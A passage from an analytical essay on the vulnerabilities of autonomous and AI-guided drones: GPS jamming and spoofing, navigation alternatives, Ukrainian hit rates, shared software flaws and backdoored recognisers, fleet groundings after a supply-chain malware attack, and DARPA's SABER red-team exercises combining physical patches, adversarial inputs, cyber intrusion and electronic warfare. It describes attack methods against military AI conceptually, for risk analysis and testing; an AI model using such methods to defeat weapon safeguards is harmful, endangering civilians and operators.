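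The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes the test as the first unequivocal demonstration that spoofing can commandeer a drone. But the control was crude and brief. The spoofer's operator can steer precisely only by knowing the drone's true position to within about a metre and predicting how its autopilot will respond. Causing a crash is much easier. Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build a spoofer from scratch in a year, and that a cheap signal simulator would be enough to confuse a commercial drone.

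The test drone used civil GPS. Military GPS signals are encrypted, so an enemy without the key can't generate convincing copies. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered civil users signed navigation data since July 2025, which makes forgery harder. Neither measure stops jamming, and some receivers switch to an unprotected signal when they lose the protected one.

### The lost RQ-170

In December 2011 Iranian state television showed a captured American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone, with little visible damage. The Iranian and American governments disagreed about how it came down.

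The fullest version of Iran's claim comes from an unnamed engineer who said he was working on the captured drone. He told The Christian Science Monitor (*Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*) that specialists had jammed its communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions. These, he said, made the drone land near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres inside Iran, as if it were landing at its base in Afghanistan. He said its underside was damaged because the ground was a few metres off the expected height.

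The United States admitted much less. A Pentagon spokesman said operators had lost control of the drone and there was "no indication of hostile activity", according to ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011). Officials later told ABC News that the drone had been on a CIA mission over Iran. President Obama first publicly confirmed that it was American when he said he had asked Iran to return it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Iran to return spy drone* (2011). Officials blamed a malfunction, and Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) identifies the navigation system as the probable cause.

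Outside experts were divided. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the Monitor that diverting a drone this way was "certainly possible", though not easy. Shepard and colleagues called Iran's claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted signals. But they also reported a conjecture that the drone switched to civil GPS whenever it lost the military signal, which would let an enemy get around the encryption by jamming the military signal and spoofing the civil one.

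Other American analysts objected that the RQ-170 steered mainly by inertial sensors, which measure its own movement, and used GPS only to correct their drift. A sudden jump of more than 225 kilometres would have conflicted with those sensors' readings. The Iranians would have had to shift the false position very slowly, or the drone's software would have had to give GPS priority over everything else. Aviation Week's *Iranian Account Of RQ-170 Loss Challenges Physics* adds that, according to US analysts, Iran took days to find the drone. That would be odd if Iran had chosen the landing site.

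The strongest evidence for Iran's account is that the drone looked intact when it was displayed, since a drone that falls from a great height usually breaks apart. Some American officials said that it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for display. Iran could plausibly have jammed the control link, and that may have been enough for the United States to lose the drone. The claim that Iran guided it to a landing is much harder to believe, because the detailed account comes from one anonymous man, and the White Sands team controlled a hovering drone only briefly, from 620 metres away.

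### Protecting the signal

Armies can protect satellite navigation from jamming with an antenna made of several elements. A jammer's signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment, and the electronics combine the copies so that signals from that direction cancel out. In theory, an antenna with *n* elements can cancel jammers in up to *n* − 1 directions. Russia has been adding elements to the Kometa antennas on its guided bombs. Ukrainians reported antennas with eight elements instead of four in March 2024, and with 12 in April 2025. Ukrainian intelligence says a version with 16 is now in mass production.

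Russian guided bombs seem to have become more accurate despite Ukrainian electronic warfare. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports a study in which journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua counted bomb craters in satellite images. They treated a hit outside open fields as a sign of accuracy, presumably because troops shelter in tree lines and buildings. Near Selydove in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters lay outside fields, 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected if the bombs had fallen at random. Near Huliaipole from May to July 2026, the number outside fields was between almost 2 and 3.5 times what would be expected at random.

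The journalists didn't know where the Russians had aimed, and they compared two different parts of the front, so terrain or the choice of targets may explain some of the change. The ratio also fell slightly between May and July, which they think may be because Ukrainian jammers were adapting. These bombs fly to fixed coordinates and aren't autonomous weapons, but an autonomous drone that navigates by satellite has the same problem. The antennas also make their users dependent on suppliers. Ukrainian intelligence has listed 37 foreign components in Kometa modules, 28 of them American.

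The 2026 war between the United States and Iran offers less measurable evidence. International Business Times' *Iran's Space Capabilities Are Growing* (2026) describes a Pentagon report on Iran's expanding ability to jam GPS, and says that US forces faced jamming in the Strait of Hormuz. Sadek and Bänsch (2026), in *GPS-Störungen*, report growing danger to ships' crews and airline pilots. The deputy commander of Iran's air force said that his pilots had used paper maps instead of GPS to attack American bases, according to NEWSru.co.il (2026), but he was explaining his own side's success and may have exaggerated. These reports establish that interference was a problem in that war, but they don't show how much it mattered, because none gives a hit rate or the number of weapons that jamming stopped.

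### Doing without the signal

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to move decisions from the pilot to the drone. With last-mile guidance, the drone only has to lock on to its target before it comes within the jammer's range. According to the CSIS study, Ukrainian software can usually recognise a target in combat from about a kilometre away, well beyond a portable jammer's range of 200 to 300 metres. In November 2025 a Ukrainian pilot with the callsign Mex described a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank. He told Reuters that "we simply could not hit it" without the extra guidance (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025).

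Each substitute for a radio signal gives the enemy something else to attack.

| Substitute | What it replaces | New dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors | Satellite position, for a short time | Regular corrections from another source |
| Matching camera images to maps | Satellite position | Clear views, and accurate stored images |
| Learned terminal guidance | The pilot's steering near the target | The recogniser and its training data |
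| Fibre-optic cable | The radio link | An unbroken cable, and the factories that make it |

**Inertial sensors** measure acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds up the measurements to estimate how far the drone has moved. An enemy can't jam them from outside, but small measurement errors accumulate. A constant error *a* in measured acceleration puts the position estimate off by about ½*at*² after time *t*. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, roughly a thousandth of gravity, the estimate is off by 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better sensors drift less but cost more. If an enemy can jam a wide enough area, or corrupt whatever corrects the drift, the position error keeps growing as the drone flies.

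**Map matching** provides such corrections. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukrainian drones compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. Long-range drones need this to cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border. A route can have more than 1,000 waypoints. The method works poorly in fog or darkness, over snow or open water, and wherever the ground has changed since the satellite images were taken. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its camera-based navigation, which tracks visible features to measure movement, at first worked only below 30 metres because there were too few usable features in view higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres. Smoke could hide landmarks from a drone's cameras, and an intruder could alter the images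 stored for map matching before launch.

Learned terminal guidance follows the target in the camera image, so patterns, covers and decoys can mislead it. It can also fail when nobody is interfering with it. CSIS reports, citing manufacturers, that VGI-9 can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. But Bohdan, a Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and didn't handle moving targets well. His remark may predate the latest versions. Even CSIS, whose account is more favourable, says that these systems reliably reach a tank but can't reliably strike its weakest part.

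**Fibre-optic cable** lets a pilot control a drone despite radio jamming. The drone unrolls the cable behind it, so it can't easily circle or double back, and a tree can snag the line. Cable is also in short supply. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a radio-controlled attack drone can cost as little as $350. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers. Russia relies on it more, so the price rise has hurt Russian units more.

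American programmes have been slow to build in such alternatives. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that several major programmes for autonomous systems, including the Replicator drone initiative, do not require the systems to be able to navigate without GPS. Each programme makes its own assumptions about whether satellites will be available.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The most quoted figures come from the CSIS study, which found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Units that had needed eight or nine drones for a target often needed only one or two. Several people in Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but the figures are estimates from interviews, and some of those people sell the equipment.

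The gain is also smaller for skilled pilots. The same study puts their success rate without autonomous guidance at 30 to 50 per cent. Raising that to 70 to 80 per cent would mean 1.4 to 2.7 times as many hits, which is useful but short of the "three to four times" in the headline finding.

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports a count of results from Jajcay's six months with one Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025, which allows a rough check. FPV, or first-person view, means the pilot steers through the drone's own camera.

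| Result without terminal guidance | Share |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% of flights |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% of flights |
| Lost to unannounced jamming by their own side | About 3% of flights |
| Lost to interference from other drones | At least 3% of flights |
| Hits when the count includes missions called off before launch | 20–30% of requests |

Of the flights that enemy jamming did not bring down, 62 per cent succeeded (43 ÷ 69). If terminal guidance had saved every jammed flight, and those flights had done as well as the rest, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to 62 per cent. To reach 70 or 80 per cent, the software would also have had to prevent other failures, such as pilots' mistakes and links lost behind buildings. It could plausibly do that, but it can't fix a warhead that fails to explode, which happened on about one flight in ten.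 The CSIS figures look possible but optimistic for a team like Jajcay's. A fair comparison would need drones with and without guidance to attack similar targets on the same days.

Terminal guidance has since become common. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the number it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, found that such drones generally still needed a person to identify the target and some communication with the operator. A year later Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, judged that AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described. AI guidance had spread through short-range drones in 2025 and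 reached drones that attack supply lines far behind the front in 2026.

One of those longer-range drones is the Hornet, which is unrelated to the small helicopter drone at White Sands. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says the Hornet can select its own target even without a connection. If crews use it that way, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon, and Ukraine had gone well beyond testing such weapons by the summer of 2026. Neither account shows how often a person still picks the target.

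Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia also uses drones with autonomous guidance, some of which struck Kyiv on 2 December. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using a computer that costs about $100. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours partly to calibrate their cameras. That would help explain why Russia gave up the protection of darkness, though he inferred this from the pattern of attacks.

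These 2026 reports all describe how many drones the armies used or what the drones can do. None gives a hit rate to compare with the 2025 figures, so the main evidence that guidance beats jamming is now that both armies keep buying guidance systems. Those purchases are good evidence that guidance helps, but they don't show whether it improves hit rates twofold or fourfold.

### What the operator gives up

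Cutting the radio link removes one way to hack the weapon, but it also prevents the operator from checking what the weapon has found, correcting its aim or calling it back.

When a drone uses autonomy only for terminal guidance, the loss of radio contact can be short. At 20 metres a second, it crosses the last 250 metres in about 12 seconds, and a person has already chosen the target. A drone that flies 200 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour with no radio is out of contact for two hours. In that time, an army convoy can leave a car park and buses can park there instead.

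Suppose an army launches 100 drones whose software picks the wrong object 5 per cent of the time. If the drones have a radio link to their pilots, jamming brings down 31 of them, the same share that Jajcay's team lost to it. The other 69 make three or four wrong choices, and if pilots catch four out of five of those, fewer than one drone on average strikes the wrong thing. Without a link, all 100 arrive and five strike the wrong thing. Apart from the 31 per cent, these figures are invented, but they show why a commander might do without the link. Correct strikes rise from about 66 to 95, though the additional wrong strikes could kill civilians, such as passengers on a bus.

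The enemy can change these numbers. Jammers are useless against drones with no link, so the enemy has more reason to use decoys. If decoys raise the share of wrong choices from 5 to 40 per cent, the army without a link wastes 40 of its 100 drones, more than it lost to jamming before.

Some drones keep the radio link but are designed to work when it is lost. VGI-9 lets the pilot make small corrections during the final dive for as long as the link lasts, then finishes the attack alone. This is better than no link, but the pilot can intervene only while the enemy's jammer is off. If the pilot realises late in the attack that the target is an ambulance, a jammer meant to protect Russian troops could block the command that would have saved it.

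## How one flaw can disable a whole class of weapons

A jammer affects only the drones within its range, but a software flaw is present in every drone that runs the same version, including those still in storage. An enemy who learns to exploit the flaw may be able to stop them all. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, the failure of many units at once from one shared cause.

A shared flaw can also lie outside the software. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's grid power, and the tsunami that followed came over the flood walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. The generators could cover for each other if one broke down, but they stood on low ground, so one flood could reach most of them. Similarly, an army might buy drones with completely different software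 and lose them all to jamming because they all navigate by satellite.

### Machines that make the same mistake

Scharre starts with the damage a single weapon can do before a person corrects it, which depends on its warhead, ammunition, speed and range, and on how long the correction takes. He compares two weapons that home in on radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself when it strikes, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If a fault makes both mistake civilian objects for enemy radars, the Harpy has far more time to find one. The operator can stop launching either weapon, but may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air.

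Scharre then considers every weapon of that type in use at the same time. Because they run identical software, if one makes a mistake, others probably will too. Human crews also make mistakes, but different people often reach different conclusions in the same situation, so he thinks thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. He worries most about large numbers of weapons attacking their own side. An enemy that only wants to disable the weapons has an easier task, since it doesn't have to control where they go.

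A year later, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017). Vignard agrees that one flaw may exist in every weapon of a class, but points out that this is already true of ordinary weapons. She thinks the difference is that people may take longer to notice a flaw in an autonomous weapon, because its operators are farther away, may not be watching when it acts, and have fewer ways to interact with it.

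Human mistakes vary less than Scharre's argument requires, as one of his own examples shows. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew. The Patriot's software had labelled the jet as a missile, the system that identifies friendly aircraft had failed, and the operator accepted the label and approved the shot. An Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". If every crew learns to trust the same software, a flaw in it can cause the same mistake in many batteries, even when a person approves each shot.

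Jamming can also disable many drones with human pilots at once, but people can change their behaviour quickly. A Patriot crew that hears about the Tornado can start doubting the software's label that day, while the software will keep producing that label until someone changes the code.

### What an average success rate hides

Two imaginary fleets of 100 drones show how a shared flaw affects a commander's planning. In fleet A, each drone independently succeeds 72 per cent of the time. In fleet B, there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has an exploit that stops every drone; otherwise, each succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

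| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes | 72 | 72 |
| Standard deviation | 4.5 | 24 |
| Chance of at least 75 successes | 29% | 82% |
| Chance of fewer than 60 successes | 0.4% | 10% |
| Chance of no successes | Practically zero | 10% |

The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from the average. For fleet A it is √(100 × 0.72 × 0.28), or about 4.5. For fleet B, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) has two parts. Ordinary scatter when there is no exploit contributes 0.9 × 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 14.4, and the possibility of losing the whole fleet contributes 80² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 576. The total is 590.4, so fleet B's standard deviation is about 24.

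Both fleets average 72 successes, so the average doesn't help a commander choose between them. Fleet B almost always scores either about 80 or nothing. A commander who needs at least 75 successes should choose fleet B, which reaches that number more often. One who needs 60 to stop an enemy from crossing a river should choose fleet A, because fleet B is about 25 times as likely to fall short.

Buying more drones protects against ordinary bad luck but not against the exploit. If fleet B grows to 200 drones, it still has a 10 per cent chance of achieving nothing. A standard formula shows how little the extra drones add. If *r* is the correlation between the results of any two drones, a fleet of *n* drones has the same relative spread as

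*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. In fleet B, *r* is (0.9 × 0.8² − 0.72²) / (0.72 × 0.28), or about 0.29. The fleet of 100 is therefore as unpredictable as a fleet of between three and four independent drones, and no number of extra drones can raise that figure above 3.5.

Peacetime trials would favour the wrong fleet for the commander at the river. Fleet B would score 80 per cent on the test range and fleet A 72 per cent. An enemy with an exploit has good reason to save it for a war, so more testing would not reveal the danger, as with a backdoored recogniser. The 10 per cent figure is invented for this example, and a real army would also have to guess it. If the enemy does have an exploit, a second wave sent after the first fails will probably fail too, unless someone fixes the flaw first.

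An exploit that stops every drone is an extreme case. A real exploit might work only within radio range or only on drones that have installed a certain update. The spread would then be smaller than fleet B's but still larger than fleet A's.

### Why nobody may notice

Vignard asks how operators would know that a weapon was working correctly if they couldn't communicate with it. They might have to wait for results, and a drone that destroys itself on impact can't report any. A weapon that stays out for a long time also gives an enemy longer to look for flaws. Vignard mentions Heartbleed, a flaw that went undiscovered in many of the world's computer systems for nearly two and a half years.

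If a weapon is already in the air when its owner finds the flaw, the owner can send it a fix, call it back or shut it down only through a working link.

Even operators who can watch the weapon may misread its behaviour, because neural networks are opaque and the operators may have grown used to surprises. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a good move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts called "non-human". If a drone takes an odd route, its operator may assume that it is avoiding a threat when it is following a false map. Vignard argues that the more often such surprises turn out well, the less useful strange behaviour is as a warning.

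An enemy can also keep an exploit hidden for longer by making it cause fewer failures. Suppose drones normally succeed 80 per cent of the time and an exploit lowers this to 60 per cent. About six of the first ten will succeed. An untouched fleet would do that badly or worse about 12 per cent of the time, so the owner could reasonably blame bad luck. After 40 drones and 24 successes, the chance of a result that bad in an untouched fleet is about 0.3 per cent, but by then the enemy has saved about eight targets. If the exploit had stopped every drone, the owner would have known something was wrong after three or four.

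### Attack or malfunction

Once the owner knows something is wrong, they still have to find out whether an enemy caused it. The second Patriot accident of 2003 shows how hard this can be even without an attack. On 2 April a battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile, and its operator brought the system to "ready". The battery was set to fire automatically, which the operator either didn't know or had forgotten, and it fired at once. Its missile shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot.

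Scharre reports that the ballistic missile did not exist. Electromagnetic interference probably produced the false track, possibly because the radars were in an unusual arrangement. Investigators never established why the Patriot's missile hit the fighter, even though they had a surviving crew and an intact battery to examine and no sign of enemy involvement. The missile may have locked on to the fighter simply because the aircraft was nearby.

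Investigating a failed autonomous drone would usually be harder. Its memory may be in pieces behind enemy lines, and nobody was on board to describe what happened. Some attacks leave no trace in the weapon. A decoy or a painted pattern, for example, can fool the recognition software without changing it, and the evidence is on the enemy's vehicle. Interference from a friendly radar can look like jamming, and a programming mistake can have the same effect as a flaw planted deliberately.

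Evidence that fits an attack and a malfunction equally well doesn't change the odds between them. Investigators who thought beforehand that a malfunction was five times as likely as an attack should still think so afterwards. In the middle of a war, they might start from even odds and still be unable to choose after examining the same wreckage.

### Grounding a fleet on suspicion

Vignard predicted that if an enemy turned an autonomous weapon against civilians or its owner's side, the owner might stop using every weapon of that class, including those the enemy had not attacked, while investigators worked out the cause.

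Something close to this happened in Germany in autumn 2026, though with reconnaissance drones. Quantum Systems, a Bavarian company, makes the Vector drone, which the German armed forces (the Bundeswehr) call the Falke. According to WinFuture's *Cyberangriff auf Quantum Systems* (2026), intruders disguised malware as an update for Qbase, the program that plans the Vector's missions, and put it on one of the company's internal servers. It reached servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers, but a check caught it before anyone transferred it to a drone.

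The Bundeswehr nevertheless grounded every type of drone it had bought from the company, which caused Quantum Systems to miss a military exercise. Federalna's *Cyber napad na njemačkog proizvođača dronova* (2026), which relays reporting by Der Spiegel, says the grounding was temporary and began in October. The company said in November that its fleet was operational and that users faced no risk. By then, three German security agencies and a public prosecutor were investigating, according to the news agency dpa's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Quantum*. Nobody had publicly identified the attackers or their motive, so the grounding may have been their aim or a side effect of an attempt to spy.

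This is good evidence that suspicion can ground a fleet, because the malware never reached a drone and the precaution covered more products than the false update did. It's weaker evidence about what an army would do in a war, because missing an exercise does little harm, while an army under attack may prefer a drone that might be compromised to no drone at all. Ukraine also uses the company's drones, and Xinhua's *德国无人机制造商遭网络攻击* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that Ukrainian forces had not commented on the attack.

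Armed forces also ground aircraft after accidents unrelated to hacking. In December 2023 the US military grounded its entire fleet of Ospreys, which take off like helicopters and fly like aeroplanes, a week after a crash off Japan killed eight people (Copp, 2023, *US military grounds entire fleet of Osprey aircraft*). A year earlier the Pentagon had grounded only some of its F-35 fighters after officials said that a faulty fuel tube "may have caused" a crash (Losey, 2022, *Pentagon grounds some F-35s after ejection on Texas runway*).

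If only some aircraft contain a suspect part, their owner can ground just those. If the suspect part is a program that every drone runs, the owner can't limit the grounding this way. But software is easier to inspect than metal in one respect, because the owner can compare each drone's file with a trusted copy and quickly clear the drones that match. If investigators suspect a backdoor in the recognition model itself, the trusted copy may contain it too. An accuracy test can't rule that out, so the owner may have no clear way to decide when the drones can fly again.

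In a wartime example, American forces kept their Patriot batteries in standby mode after the loss of the Tornado, to prevent automatic firing. This was milder than a grounding, since crews could still respond to a threat, but it added a step to every engagement. When the false missile track appeared nine days later, the operator took that step by bringing the battery to "ready", which caused it to fire at the F/A-18.

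Whether an owner should ground a fleet depends on what a compromised weapon could do. Suppose the owner of fleet B hears a rumour of an exploit and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If the exploit only stops the drones, launching all 100 still produces 40 successes on average, while grounding them produces none. If the exploit could send the drones against the owner's troops, even a 5 per cent chance that the rumour is true might be enough reason to ground them. An enemy's bluff is therefore more likely to ground a fleet if it claims that the drones can be turned on their owner than if it claims only that they will fail.

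### How far different software helps

An army could reduce the risk of losing everything by buying more than one type of drone. If half the drones in fleet B had different software, each half would still succeed 80 per cent of the time unless exploited, and have a 10 per cent chance of being vulnerable to an exploit the enemy holds. The average would remain 72. How much this reduces the risk depends on how often an exploit for one half also works on the other.

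| If an exploit works on one half, chance that the other half is also stopped | Both halves stopped | Exactly one half stopped | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (unrelated flaws) | 1% | 18% | 17 |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 21 |
| 100% (the same flaw) | 10% | 0% | 24 |

If the two types have unrelated flaws, the chance of losing the whole fleet falls from 10 to 1 per cent. But the chance of losing at least half of it rises from 10 to 19 per cent, because the enemy now has two programs in which to find a flaw. Using two types is therefore a good choice only if the army can fight on with 40 successes.

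The first row of the table is optimistic. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reviews evidence that separately developed programs often fail in the same places. In a classic experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. Two studies from 2026 repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found many shared failures. If rival contractors use the same AI model to write code for weapons, an army that buys a program from each may find that both have the same flaws.

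The mathematics behind this goes back to Eckhardt and Lee. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that one program fails in situation *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that another does. Ghanem uses the formula for an AI that writes code and another that checks it, but it also fits two target recognisers. If their errors in any given situation are otherwise unrelated, the chance that both fail is

E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

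where E is the average over all situations and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the two programs find the same situations hard.

For example, two recognisers might each miss 41 per cent of targets at dusk and 1 per cent at other times. If a tenth of attacks take place at dusk, each misses 5 per cent overall. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same target 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01², or about 1.7 per cent, nearly seven times as high. An enemy that discovers this can move its vehicles only at dusk, when both recognisers miss the same target 17 per cent of the time.

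Buying from two companies doesn't guarantee different weaknesses. Both companies may have started from the same base model or trained on the same public pictures. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues' finding that the errors of AI models are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. Attacks built for one model can also work on another, which can further reduce the benefit of using two, though Shrestha and colleagues' roof pattern showed that this happens too erratically to cancel the benefit. An army would have to test both its models against the same attacks to find out how many weaknesses they share.

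Larger differences are more likely to help. A drone that finds vehicles by radar, for instance, doesn't depend on daylight. Ghanem cites theoretical work by Littlewood and Miller showing that programs built by deliberately different methods can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were unrelated. This happens when one program is strong where the other is weak. But a radar drone and a camera drone may still share a flight controller, an update server or a navigation signal, and a flaw in any of these could stop both.

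Diversity also takes more money and time. Vignard describes a trade-off between using different systems to limit shared failures and using common standards so that weapons can work together. Different suppliers' algorithms can also interact in ways that nobody planned. Her example is two online booksellers whose automatic pricing programs, each following its own rules, reacted to each other until a textbook that normally sold for less than $40 cost more than $23 million. Two types of drone sharing airspace could react to each other badly too, and testers would have to fly them together to find out.

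Every additional type needs its own spare parts, training and software fixes, and takes a share of the testing budget. With 600 test flights, an army can measure an 80 per cent success rate to within about 3 percentage points. If it splits those flights among three types, the margin for each grows to between 5 and 6 points, and testers have a third as many chances to find each type's rare faults. A small army may get more protection from testing one type thoroughly than from buying three that it understands poorly.

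Updating in stages is a cheaper way to diversify a fleet's software. The army installs each update on part of the fleet and leaves the rest on the previous version for a few weeks. If the update contains malicious code, some drones escape it. But the drones awaiting the update keep any flaw it was meant to fix, and the update itself may help an enemy find that flaw.

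## Testing and defending autonomous weapons against attack

Buying different types of drone limits the damage from a shared flaw, but it is still better to find the flaw before an enemy does. In the tests that GAO reviewed in 2018, testers looked for ways into a weapon's computers. To learn whether an enemy can also mislead the weapon's AI, testers have to attack the whole machine outdoors while its sensors are running.

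### DARPA's SABER exercises

SABER, the DARPA programme behind the eight-point diagram, is meant to test autonomous weapons against attack. Its premise is that the operational risks are largely unknown. Researchers have deceived AI many times, but mostly in laboratories where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), these results may not show how well the attacks would work in real operations. The danger could be smaller than the laboratory results imply, or larger if an enemy combines several methods.

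The programme therefore combines four kinds of attack: physical objects such as patches, adversarial inputs to the AI, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare. According to Bastian's slides, no earlier work had used all four together. An attacker might stop a drone by combining two steps that would each fail alone, first jamming its satellite signal so that it has to navigate by camera, then using smoke to hide the landmarks the camera needs.

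DARPA planned two exercises with existing machines.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive across difficult terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, laser ranging and radar | Cameras, with thermal imaging as an option |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | In any direction |
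| What the attackers try to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions that succeed |

The ground vehicles apparently come from RACER, the programme that also produced the Fort Knox vehicles. The attackers target the vehicle's perception, which includes its estimate of its own position, its labels for the objects around it and the three-dimensional map it builds from them. An error in perception spreads to the planner, which decides where the vehicle can safely drive. If the software labels tall grass as rock, for example, the planner may slow down or detour. In the drone exercise, the attackers can combine electronic warfare with false sensor data.

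Each exercise takes nine months, with experiments at the end of the first, third, sixth and ninth. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that each experiment lasts at least seven days and that the red team will receive different amounts of information, from full access to none. This should show how much secrecy protects a weapon, which RAND could test only on tiny pictures. The red team may also poison data but, like a real enemy, will have no guarantee that the machine's developers will train on it.

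The machines will probably operate one at a time, so the exercises won't show how an error spreads through a swarm. The red team will share what it learns with the developers, but DARPA's programme doesn't include making their machines more robust.

DARPA had published no results from the exercises by early December 2026. It had planned to start in November 2025, and after four months of preparation the ground exercise would have ended around early December 2026. But Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced its two-year, $4 million SABER contract only in May, so the schedule has probably slipped. Kitware is developing the physical attacks and will take part in field tests. The results may remain unpublished even after the exercises finish, because participants need a security clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

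It is also unclear who will use the methods afterwards. DARPA named DOT&E as one of the organisations that would take them over, but soon after, the Pentagon cut most of that office's civilian posts.

### How DARPA scores the attackers

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with the formula

*R* = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*).

*P* is the share of normal performance that the machine keeps under attack. *T* and *C* are the time and money needed to create the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ add up to one. An attack that does more damage, or takes less time or money to create, makes the sum smaller and *R* larger.

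Suppose an attack cuts a vehicle's speed from 10 to 4 miles an hour, so *P* = 4/10 = 0.4. If *T* = 0.5, *C* = 0.2 and the weights are equal, the sum is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.37, and *R* is about 2.7.

The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two attacks. With equal weights, an attack that costs nothing, takes no time and has no effect (*P* = 1, *T* = 0, *C* = 0) scores 3, higher than the attack that took away most of the vehicle's speed. If performance gets 80 per cent of the weight and time and cost get 10 per cent each, the ineffective attack scores 1.25 and the damaging one about 2.6.

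DARPA wants *R* to rise by 10, 20 and finally 40 per cent above the level in the first experiment. If *R* starts at 2.7 and the weights are equal, the red team could reach the 40 per cent goal by cutting *T* from 0.5 to about 0.19, without slowing the vehicle any further. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the vehicle is more vulnerable than anyone thought, and a reader would need to see *P* separately to judge whether it is.

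Bastian's slides define *P* as performance under attack divided by performance without an attack, but for the drone exercise they list the failure rate as the numerator and the success rate as the denominator. Suppose 80 per cent of missions succeed without an attack and 20 per cent succeed under one. Dividing the failure rate under attack by the normal success rate gives *P* = 0.8/0.8 = 1, as if the attack had done nothing. An attack that did nothing would leave the failure rate at 20 per cent and give *P* = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so it would wrongly appear more damaging. *P* falls with damage only if DARPA compares success rates in both cases, which here gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the damaging attack.

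The slides also call 1/*R* a proxy for operational security risk. But a low value means high risk, because a cheap and devastating attack makes 1/*R* small.

### Training against deception

Adversarial training doesn't have to wait for an enemy's trick to come to light. For each training image, the program looks for the small change that raises the error most, then adjusts the network to reduce the error on the changed image. In the earlier notation, it tries to minimise

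max *L*(*f*(*x*₁ + *d*), *y*₁) + … + max *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ + *d*), *y*ₙ),

where each "max" means the worst change *d* within the permitted limit, chosen separately for each image. If the program takes ten steps to find each change, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing.

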